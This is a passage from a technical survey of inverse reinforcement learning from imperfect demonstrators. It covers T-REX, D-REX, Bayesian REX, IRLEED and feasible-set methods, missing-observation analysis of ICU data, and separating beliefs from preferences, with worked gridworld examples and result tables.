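- They decided for themselves when the task was finished, while the imitating agent always had to act for exactly 200 steps.
- Some stopped just before the door was fully open, where the scored reward was highest.
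- Some hammering demonstrations scored so low that Orsini and colleagues suspected they were failures.

Pauses alone could mislead an IRL method. If someone waits on nine steps out of ten and acts on the other, a Boltzmann learner with β = 1 will infer that waiting is worth ln 9 (about 2.2) more than acting.

These differences changed which designs worked best. D is the probability the classifier gives that a step came from the demonstrator. With the program's demonstrations, the best reward for training the policy was ln D − ln(1 − D), which Adversarial IRL uses. With human demonstrations, it was −ln(1 − D), which the original GAIL uses. Showing the classifier both states and actions helped with most of the program's demonstrations, but leaving out the actions worked better with human ones. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is because the agent had to make similar movements at a different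 speed to fit its fixed number of steps. Human demonstrations also worked better with smaller classifiers, lower learning rates and more regularisation, which suggests that the classifiers overfitted to people's quirks.

They attribute the change in the best reward to differences in how the two rewards penalise mismatches. With an ideal classifier, the first reward minimises the KL divergence from the demonstrator's behaviour, and the second minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69. If a policy matches a person perfectly except that it spends 1 per cent of its time in states the person never visits, the KL divergence is infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0035. An agent that has to keep moving after a person would have stopped may be unable to avoid such states.

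Orsini and colleagues caution that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. They also scored the policies by each task's built-in reward, so the results are about imitation and don't show which method would recover a person's reward. Still, the results show that a ranking based on synthetic demonstrations can change when people provide the demonstrations.

### When the record omits what the doctor knew

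Behaviour can also look irrational because the record is incomplete. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who choose between two treatments according to blood pressure. They give treatment A to the quarter of patients whose pressure is low and treatment B to the rest. If the data leave out blood pressure, standard IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. A Boltzmann learner with β = 1 values B more than A by ln 3 (about 1.1) for every patient, including those who need A.

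The data fit equally well if the doctors are always right and the record is missing information. Benac and colleagues assume this and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make the observed decisions optimal.

They describe this as finding the smallest change to the recorded observations, but their algorithm makes the change in the reward. Each patient's stay n has its own adjustments z, and the reward for action a in recorded state x is

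r(x, a) + Σₖ κ(x, μₖ) z(n, k, a).

The first term is shared by all stays. The function κ is close to 1 when x is near the centre μₖ and close to 0 when it is far away, so each adjustment affects only similar recorded states. The method then works as follows:

1. Set every adjustment to zero and fit the shared reward with maximum causal entropy IRL.
2. Freeze the shared reward. Fit the adjustments so that they make the observed actions more probable, with a penalty on their size.
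3. Average the total size of the adjustments over all stays, as a measure of how much information may be missing.

The penalty counts an adjustment once per stay, however many decisions it affects, because a single unrecorded fact can influence many decisions.

Benac and colleagues first tested this on simulated tasks in which they deliberately hid information. In one, an agent turned left or right at a junction according to a hidden instruction. Around the junction, standard IRL predicted 68 per cent of actions correctly and the adjusted version 99.6 per cent. The average size of the adjustment was 1.2 with one hidden instruction, 1.1 when the same instruction governed two turns, and 2.7 when each turn had its own. In a cancer treatment simulator, the size rose from 0.54 to 1.65 as they hid more of the patient's state.

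They then applied the method to 1,684 intensive care stays by patients with low blood pressure at a Boston hospital. Each hour, clinicians could give intravenous fluid, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| Information given to the learner | Actions predicted, standard IRL | Actions predicted, with adjustments | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
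| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

As expected of a measure of missing information, the size fell by more than half when the learner received all the measurements and barely changed when it received only weakly predictive ones.

The rise in accuracy to about 90 per cent is weaker evidence, because the method fits its adjustments to the same actions it is scored on. Each stay has 120 adjustments, one for each combination of 30 centres and four actions, but the average stay has only about 59 recorded decisions. The penalty keeps most adjustments small, but accuracy would still rise even if the record were complete and the clinicians were simply inconsistent.

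The size of the adjustments is ambiguous for a similar reason. Two doctors with different habits would need different adjustments even if their patients were identical. The method assumes that the decisions were close to optimal, so it cannot test whether they were. It also doesn't repair the shared reward, which would still favour B for everyone in the blood pressure example. Benac and colleagues suggest treating large adjustments as a reason to improve data collection or to be cautious about later analyses.

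### Telling beliefs from preferences

A doctor may also choose a treatment because of a false belief about its effects. Economists who use dynamic discrete choice models treat such beliefs as separate from preferences, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* explains when the two can be told apart from behaviour.

Behaviour alone provides too little information. In the earlier example with two states and two actions, a policy consists of two probabilities but depends on nine unknowns: four rewards for the state–action pairs, four believed transition probabilities and a discount factor. The researcher has to assume most of these values or get them from other data.

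If the reward is known, behaviour can reveal beliefs. In the survey's example, a 2025 study of professional tennis players, Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form beliefs could take. This let them infer how players thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. They argue that players served suboptimally because these beliefs were distorted.

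More often, researchers assume the beliefs and infer the reward. Under "rational expectations", they assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can estimate from the record. They also need to know the discount factor and restrict the reward, for instance by fixing the value of an anchor action.

The same choices can suggest a false belief or a preference, depending on what the analyst assumes. Suppose a tennis player wins 60 per cent of points when serving wide and 70 per cent when serving down the middle, but serves wide 60 per cent of the time. For simplicity, this example ignores the need to be unpredictable and assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 10, where winning the point is worth 1. If the server cares only about winning, the choices imply a false belief that serving wide is 4 percentage points better. If the server instead has rational expectations,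 and so knows the true win rates, the choices imply that enjoyment adds 0.14 to the value of serving wide.

Both explanations fit the record perfectly. If a coach showed the server the true percentages, the server would switch to the middle under the first explanation but not under the second. The survey warns that methods learning directly from recorded transitions, without estimating their probabilities, still implicitly assume rational expectations.

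Observing people in more than one environment can also help. The survey cites a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that behavior in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. The result holds only if the learner knows the dynamics and the discount factor, and it would not protect against false beliefs about either environment.

The survey presents no new human data, but it describes field experiments that test whether a model can predict how people respond to a change. Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee and colleagues (2026) each fitted a model to a control group and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would differ. Lee and colleagues studied people reading serialised fiction one episode at a time, and used quitting as an anchor action with a reward of zero.

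Such experiments are a harder test than predicting more choices under the same conditions, but how much they reveal about the reward depends on what changed. If a price rise subtracts a known amount from the reward and changes nothing else, every shaped version of the reward predicts the same response. A change in where actions lead, such as a new road, can distinguish between these versions.

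## Combined methods that relax an assumption

If a learner holds a false assumption fixed, the error distorts the reward it infers. Combined methods drop one assumption and replace it with extra information, such as a ranking of the demonstrations or a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses. Shah and colleagues, for example, used tasks with known rewards to learn the demonstrator's planning faults. "Hybrid IRL" is also the name of a 2024 method that mixes demonstrations into policy training to save computation rather than to relax an assumption.

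### Rankings in place of optimal behaviour

A bad demonstration becomes useful once someone ranks it against others. In the gridworld, suppose a person compares two pairs of walks, none of them optimal. They rank the direct route above the roundabout one, and wandering near the start above going in and out of the mud. The first two walks differ only in how soon they reach the goal, so the goal's weight must be positive. The other two differ only in mud, so the mud's weight must be negative.

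Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, turned this idea into a method called T-REX. A neural network gives each state a reward, and R(τ) is the sum of those rewards along trajectory τ. For every pair in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the loss includes the term

−log[ exp(R(τⱼ)) / (exp(R(τᵢ)) + exp(R(τⱼ))) ].

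The fraction is the model's probability for the stated ranking, so training raises the total reward of the better trajectory relative to the worse one. A reward of zero everywhere gives each ranking a probability of one half, so it no longer fits as well as a useful reward. Fitting the network doesn't require planning or a record of the demonstrator's actions. The learner then trains a policy on the fitted reward.

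Twelve trajectories provide only 66 pairs, so Brown and colleagues cut them into short clips and gave each clip the rank of its full trajectory. This gives the network thousands of pairs to learn from, although some are labeled wrongly because a weak player can play well for a short time.

T-REX was tested on eight Atari games. For each game, the demonstrations came from 12 stages of a game-playing program's training and were ranked by their true scores. The table shows the best average score over three random seeds for T-REX and GAIL.

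| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games and more than doubled its score in four. A high score did not always mean that it had learned the reward well. In Q\*bert, the learned reward tracked the true score poorly on new trajectories, and the policy succeeded by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic absent from the demonstrations. In Pong, the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored zero in Hero, which Brown and colleagues attribute to poor extrapolation and the game's complexity.

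### When rankings mislead

T-REX tolerates a moderate number of random ranking errors, up to about 15 per cent of pairs on a simulated hopping robot. Brown and colleagues also paid people online to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. Their answers matched the true scores on 63 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX trained on these answers still outperformed the demonstrator in five of the eight games. On the robot tasks, ranking demonstrations from later stages of training above earlier ones worked about as well as the true ranking in most tests.

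Systematic errors are more dangerous because they all bias the learned reward in the same direction. For example, someone who ranks walks only by arrival time will put the direct route above the detour. With the goal's weight at 1, this ranking implies that the mud's weight is above −0.171, although its true value is −0.5. T-REX can learn from poor demonstrations, but it still needs someone to rank them accurately.

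Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the need for a judge. Their method, D-REX, works as follows:

1. Train a policy to copy the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the copy with several levels of added noise.
3. Rank trajectories with less noise above those with more.
4. Apply T-REX to these rankings.

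Features that become more common as noise increases are probably bad, and those that become rarer are probably good. A feature that stays equally common probably doesn't matter. On simulated robots and Atari games, D-REX could significantly outperform the demonstrator without human rankings.

This reasoning assumes that the demonstrator does better than chance and that more noise makes the copy worse. The motorway driver who prefers the right lane but usually keeps left out of habit violates both assumptions. This driver uses the right lane on 18 per cent of stretches and gets an average reward of 0.18 per stretch, while a completely random driver uses it half the time and gets 0.5. D-REX would still rank the habitual driving first and infer that the driver dislikes the right lane. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that performance may not fall steadily as noise increases in more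 complex tasks.

Brown and colleagues proved a condition under which a learned reward is certain to improve on the demonstrator. Let e be the largest error in the learned reward at any state. If the learned policy has the same feature expectations as the best one, the demonstrator's shortfall from optimal must exceed

2e / (1 − γ).

A demonstrator who takes the direct route in the gridworld, where the goal is worth 1, falls short by 0.296. With γ = 0.9, the guarantee therefore requires every error to be below about 0.015. Larger errors may also be harmless, but the theorem doesn't cover them. If the demonstrator is nearly optimal, the errors must be even smaller, because there is little left to improve.

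Brown and colleagues also proved that comparisons can narrow the possible rewards quickly. If each comparison cut the permitted weights at random, seven would be enough to remove 99 per cent of them. Comparisons between noisy copies of one policy are not random, so the real reduction may be slower.

### A posterior from rankings

T-REX and D-REX return a single reward. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, instead compute a posterior over rewards. Their method, Bayesian REX, first trains a network to describe each state with a short list of features, then freezes those features. The reward becomes w·φ(s), and adding up the features along trajectory i gives a fixed list Φᵢ. The posterior is

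P(w | rankings) ∝ P(w) Π exp(β w·Φⱼ) / (exp(β w·Φᵢ) + exp(β w·Φⱼ)),

where the product covers every pair in which j ranks above i, and β sets how reliable the rankings are.

Unlike PolicyWalk, Bayesian REX doesn't plan for each reward it considers. It only multiplies weights by feature totals, so it drew 100,000 reward samples in five minutes on a laptop. Its policies matched or beat those from methods that return one reward. The samples also give bounds on a policy's performance, as in Brown and Niekum's earlier work. Brown and colleagues used these bounds to detect policies that exploit errors in a learned reward.

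The posterior contains only the information in the rankings, which give the order of the options but not how far apart their rewards are. Suppose a person ranks the detour above the direct route, and the direct route above wandering. With the goal's weight at 1, these comparisons hold for any mud weight between −0.9 and −0.171. For β = 10 and a flat prior, the posterior peaks at −0.54, halfway between the limits. This is close to the true weight of −0.5 only by luck, since a person whose true weight was −0.2 would give the same rankings and so produce the same peak.

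Freezing the features also limits the posterior to uncertainty about the weights of the features the network has learned. If those features leave out something the person cares about, the posterior can still be narrow.

### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Rankings require a judgement about performance. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, ask only that the learner know which demonstrator produced each trajectory. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that all the demonstrators share a true reward with weights θ, but that demonstrator i acts on slightly wrong weights θ + εᵢ. The demonstrator chooses actions with probability

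πᵢ(a | s) ∝ exp(βᵢ Qᵢ(s, a)),

where Qᵢ is the soft action value for the reward that demonstrator i perceives. The bias εᵢ describes what the demonstrator gets wrong about the reward, and the precision βᵢ describes how consistently it acts on that reward.

The learner fits θ and every εᵢ and βᵢ together by maximum likelihood. Let gᵢ be demonstrator i's observed feature totals minus those its current model predicts. One step of fitting changes the parameters in proportion to these gradients:

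- for the shared weights, Σᵢ βᵢ gᵢ
- for each bias, βᵢ gᵢ
- for each precision, (θ + εᵢ)·gᵢ.

More precise demonstrators therefore have more influence on the shared reward. A demonstrator's precision rises when its observed behaviour earns more of the reward it is assumed to perceive than the model predicts.

The likelihood alone cannot separate θ from the biases, because adding 0.3 to a shared weight and subtracting 0.3 from everyone's bias leaves every prediction unchanged. The practical version therefore penalises large biases, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrators' errors roughly cancel. Suppose three equally precise walkers act as if the mud's weight were −0.2, −0.4 and −0.9. Minimising the sum of squared biases sets the estimated shared weight to the mean of these values, −0.5. If all three exaggerated the harm of mud by a further 0.3, the estimate would move to −0.8.

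A demonstrator can also be precise without being competent. A walker who always takes the muddy route out of habit is consistent, so the method may give that walker a high β and a large influence on the reward.

Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators in a gridworld at each of 121 combinations of bias and precision. On average, policies from IRLEED did 30.3 per cent better than those from standard maximum entropy IRL. This test suits IRLEED because the demonstrators followed its behavioural model exactly and their biases came from a distribution centred on zero.

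For larger tasks, they added the same idea to IQ-Learn, an imitation method that represents the reward and policy through one set of action values. They also compared their method with ILEED, an earlier method that estimates skill but ignores the environment's dynamics and assumes unbiased demonstrators. The table gives results from fixed data sets. In the first two rows, returns are scaled so that the best demonstrator's return is 1, and the demonstrators had low precision and large biases. The other rows give game scores.

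| Task and data | IQ-Learn | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Lunar Lander | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Space Invaders, program only | 754 | 783 | 768 |
| Space Invaders, program and people | 755 | 802 | 910 |
| Q*bert, program only | 8,092 | 5,926 | 8,049 |
| Q*bert, program and people | 8,182 | 5,511 | 9,336 |

Adding human games raised IRLEED's scores by 16 to 18 per cent but barely changed IQ-Learn's. The human recordings differed from the simulator in colour and frame rate, so IRLEED was partly correcting for the recording process rather than the players' skill. On the simulated hopping robot, IRLEED learned better than IQ-Learn from a mixture of good and bad demonstrations, but worse than it would have from the best demonstrator's data alone.

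Outside the gridworld, these scores measure how well the policies performed, not how accurate the rewards were. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that IRLEED recovers a better reward than standard IRL.

### Bounds on how much a demonstrator loses

The feasible reward set is the set of all rewards consistent with the demonstrations under the learner's constraints. Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, showed how data from imperfect demonstrators can shrink this set without a model of how those demonstrators make mistakes. They assume that the first demonstrator is optimal and that the learner knows a limit ξᵢ on how much value each of the others loses. A reward is feasible if, from every starting state, it makes the first demonstrator optimal and keeps every other demonstrator's loss within its limit.

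An optimal walker who takes the detour shows that the mud's weight, w, is below −0.171. Suppose another walker takes the direct route, and the learner knows that this choice loses at most 0.4 in value. The detour is worth −0.154 − 0.9w more than the direct route, so w must be at least −0.62. The second walker's choice therefore limits how bad the mud can be, while the optimal walker's detour sets no such limit.

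An imperfect demonstrator helps identify the reward only if it acts differently from the optimal one and loses little by doing so. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, a limit of 1/(1 − γ) or more on its loss adds no information, because no policy can lose more than that.

Poiani and colleagues proved that estimating the smaller set always requires at least as much data as estimating the set for a single optimal demonstrator. It can require much more when imperfect demonstrators behave randomly, because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of actions they rarely take. Their analysis assumes the learner can request samples from any state, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible with recorded behaviour.

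### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* drops the remaining optimal demonstrator. Let d_k give the share of discounted time that demonstrator k spends on each state–action pair. Rewards are non-negative and sum to 1. With a stated limit ε_k on each demonstrator's loss, a reward r is feasible if

max over policies π of r·d_π − r·d_k ≤ ε_k for every k.

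Each demonstrator's behaviour rules out some rewards, and the learner keeps those that satisfy every constraint. All the constraints are linear once the learner adds a variable for the value of each state, so a linear programme can search the remaining rewards.

Two imperfect walkers can still bound the mud's weight, with the goal's weight again fixed at 1. One takes the direct route and loses at most 0.4 compared with the best route, so the mud's weight is at least −0.62. The other takes the detour but first goes back to the start once, reaching the goal after six steps instead of four, and loses at most 0.15. If mud were harmless, this walker would lose more than 0.15 compared with the direct route, so the mud's weight is at most −0.14. Together, the two walkers place the weight between −0.62 and −0.14.

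The paper proves that this approach can work in two situations. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and the limits are small. In the second, every demonstrator may be poor, but for each seriously wrong reward there is a demonstrator whose limit excludes it. The second result requires tight limits, because a demonstrator who performs much better than its limit requires rules out few rewards.

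The paper also constructs cases where other methods fail. In one, a nearly perfect demonstrator usually picks the right one of two actions, and many useless demonstrators always pick the wrong action. Maximum entropy IRL fits all their choices together, so with enough useless demonstrators it infers that the wrong action is better. The useless demonstrators don't affect the feasible set, because their stated limit of 1 rules out no reward functions. The example assumes that the maximum entropy learner gives them a positive β. With a β of zero, they wouldn't affect its result either.

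The example against T-REX has one perfect demonstrator, two mediocre ones and one bad one. The rankings put the first three above the bad one but don't compare those three with each other. T-REX gives all the reward to the action that the mediocre demonstrators prefer. Adding comparisons that rank the perfect demonstrator above each mediocre one would reverse this result.

### Tests on portals and arithmetic

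The main experiment used 20 by 20 grids with 20 portals that carry an agent from one cell to another. Each demonstrator knew how to use some of the portals and ignored the rest. The error is the difference, under the inferred reward, between the best possible value and the value of the truly optimal policy, averaged over 20 random maps.

| Demonstrators | Method | Error with 1 | Error with 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
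| Each knows a different portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a different portal | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

In the first two rows, no demonstrator improves on the others, but together they cover every portal. The feasible-set method combines what each demonstrator knows, while maximum entropy IRL learns from their average behaviour.

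A low error on this measure doesn't by itself show that a reward is useful, because a constant reward rates every policy equally and so has an error of zero. The feasible-set method avoids constant rewards through its comparison with a poor baseline policy. Also, the maximum entropy method used β = 1 for every demonstrator, so the test doesn't show how well it would do with fitted temperatures.

A second experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to score solutions to arithmetic problems. Each problem took one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote the placeholder "unknown" in place of the others. The win rate is the share of problems on which the trained model scored the correct solution higher than one with a single wrong tool name.

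The feasible-set method had an average win rate of 0.702 across tests with one to five demonstrators, compared with 0.323 for maximum entropy IRL. Guessing would give 0.5. The feasible-set method's win rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five.

The feasible-set method also used more information. Its baseline was a solution with every tool name replaced by "unknown", the same mistake the demonstrators made. Comparing the demonstrations with this baseline cancels out the mistakes and leaves the correct calls. A researcher would rarely have such a precise example of what people do when they don't know the answer.

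### When a stated bound is wrong

The recovery guarantees require every stated limit to be at least as large as the demonstrator's true loss, which is 0.296 for the direct walker. This table shows how the stated limit affects the lowest mud weight the learner allows.

| Stated limit on the loss | Lowest permitted mud weight | Is the true weight of −0.50 permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −0.28 | No |
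| 0.296 | −0.50 | Yes |
| 0.40 | −0.62 | Yes |
| 1.00 | −1.28 | Yes |

A limit that is too large leaves more rewards to choose from, but one that is too small excludes the true reward. More demonstrations cannot restore the true reward, because each new constraint can only shrink the set of candidate rewards.

The mistake may not show up in the data either. A constant reward makes every demonstrator optimal, so it satisfies even a false limit, and the feasible set is never empty. Outside knowledge about the reward can expose a contradiction. For instance, if the learner knows that the goal is worth 1, the walker who returns to the start loses at least 0.125 at any mud weight, because the clean detour is worth that much more. No reward would then satisfy a limit of 0.05.

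Choosing a limit is also difficult because its meaning depends on the reward's scale. A coach may know that one racing driver is nearly as good as another, but not how much value the weaker driver loses when all rewards sum to 1. When the limits are unknown, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* suggests starting with generous ones and lowering them gradually while monitoring validation performance and constraint violations, but it leaves finding a better method as an open problem. Both experiments set every limit to 0.1, so they don't show how quickly performance falls when the limits are wrong.

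### Estimating what the demonstrator believes

A demonstrator may also act badly because of a false belief about the environment. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) defined a problem in which the learner estimates the demonstrator's reward, the transition probabilities the demonstrator believes in, and the true transition probabilities. It argued that a wrong transition model can distort the inferred reward, so learning the reward and the transition model together may be better.

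Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give this problem a Bayesian form. In outline, if M is the transition model the demonstrator believes in, the posterior is

P(R, M | D) ∝ P(R) P(M) Π π(a | s; R, M),

where the product covers the demonstrated actions. The prior on M states how accurate the learner expects the demonstrator's beliefs to be.

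This prior matters because, as with the tennis player's serves, actions alone cannot separate beliefs from preferences. Suppose a walker takes the detour and the learner knows that mud is not sticky. A learner with a strong prior that the walker's beliefs are accurate will infer that the walker dislikes mud, while one with a weak prior may infer that the walker believes mud is sticky. If the walker took the detour only because of that mistaken belief, the strong prior leads to the wrong reward.

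Wei and colleagues found that the learned policy is robust when the prior treats the demonstrator's model as highly accurate. They confirmed this on simulated robots, where their algorithms also outperformed leading methods that learn from fixed data sets. The policy's performance doesn't show that the learner can recover a demonstrator's false belief, and assuming accurate beliefs comes close to the rational expectations that economists often impose.

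Recorded transitions can help the learner judge which beliefs are accurate, but only where people have been. If nobody has stepped into the mud, the record contains no evidence about whether it is sticky.

### Choosing one reward from those that fit

Even with correct constraints, many rewards usually remain feasible. Planning with an arbitrary one may fail in a new environment, while planning for the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses the average, or centroid, of the rewards in a bounded part of the feasible set. As with the posterior mean in Bayesian IRL, planning with this average minimises the average loss over those rewards.

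The result depends on which rewards the learner averages over. Lazzati and Metelli proved that even a uniform prior on rewards between −1 and 1 can make some policies more likely than others to be the one demonstrated. They instead limit the values and the advantages, where an advantage is how much better or worse an action is than following the policy. This gives every deterministic policy equal weight when the demonstrator is assumed to be optimal, and the average then has a simple formula. Apart from scale and an added constant, it gives the following rewards for visited states:

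| Behavioural model | Average reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|
| Optimality | 1 if the demonstrator takes a, otherwise 0 |
| Maximum causal entropy | log π(a given s) |
| Boltzmann rationality | log π(a given s) minus the log of the most likely action's probability |

The learner can estimate these rewards from the demonstrations without planning or knowing the transition probabilities. If an optimal demonstrator visits each of 100 states in at least 5 per cent of trajectories, about 150 trajectories are enough to find the average exactly with 95 per cent probability. If the behavioural model is correct, planning with the average in the original environment gives an optimal policy for the true reward.

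In a new environment, the average mostly rewards repeating the demonstrator's actions. Lazzati and Metelli tested it in grids where each direction control moved the agent the opposite way. The resulting policies still favored the demonstrated actions in the same cells. That makes sense if the demonstrator cared about the actions themselves, but not if they were trying to reach a place.

In the blocked gridworld, a robot first watches an optimal walker take the detour. If the upper middle cell is then blocked, a robot using the average reward would cross the mud, because it gets 1 per step for staying in the end state, as the demonstrator did. Crossing is right if the mud's true weight is −0.5 and wrong if it is −2. No way of averaging could be right in both cases, because the demonstrations are the same.

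The average also preserves the demonstrator's habits. For the walker who steps into the mud 52 per cent of the time, the Boltzmann formula gives a reward of 0 for stepping right, into the mud, and −0.08 for moving up. A robot that plans with this reward steps into the mud every time.

### What each method requires

| Method | Assumption dropped | Information required | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
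| T-REX | Demonstrations are nearly optimal | Rankings of trajectories | Systematic ranking errors enter the reward |
| D-REX | Someone can rank the demonstrations | A demonstrator who does better than chance | Noise can improve on a bad habit |
| Bayesian REX | One reward is enough | Rankings, a prior and useful features | The posterior doesn't cover missing features |
| IRLEED | All demonstrators are equally skilled and unbiased | The source of each trajectory | Biases that everyone shares look like preferences |
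| Poiani and colleagues | Every demonstrator is optimal | One optimal demonstrator and limits on the others' losses | Limits that are too small exclude the true reward |
| *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* | At least one demonstrator is optimal | Limits on every demonstrator's loss and a poor baseline policy | False limits may go unnoticed |
| Wei and colleagues | The demonstrator's beliefs are known | A prior on how accurate those beliefs are | False beliefs can still look like preferences |
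| Lazzati and Metelli | Outside knowledge can single out one reward | A correct behavioural model | The reward favours repeating actions, including habits |
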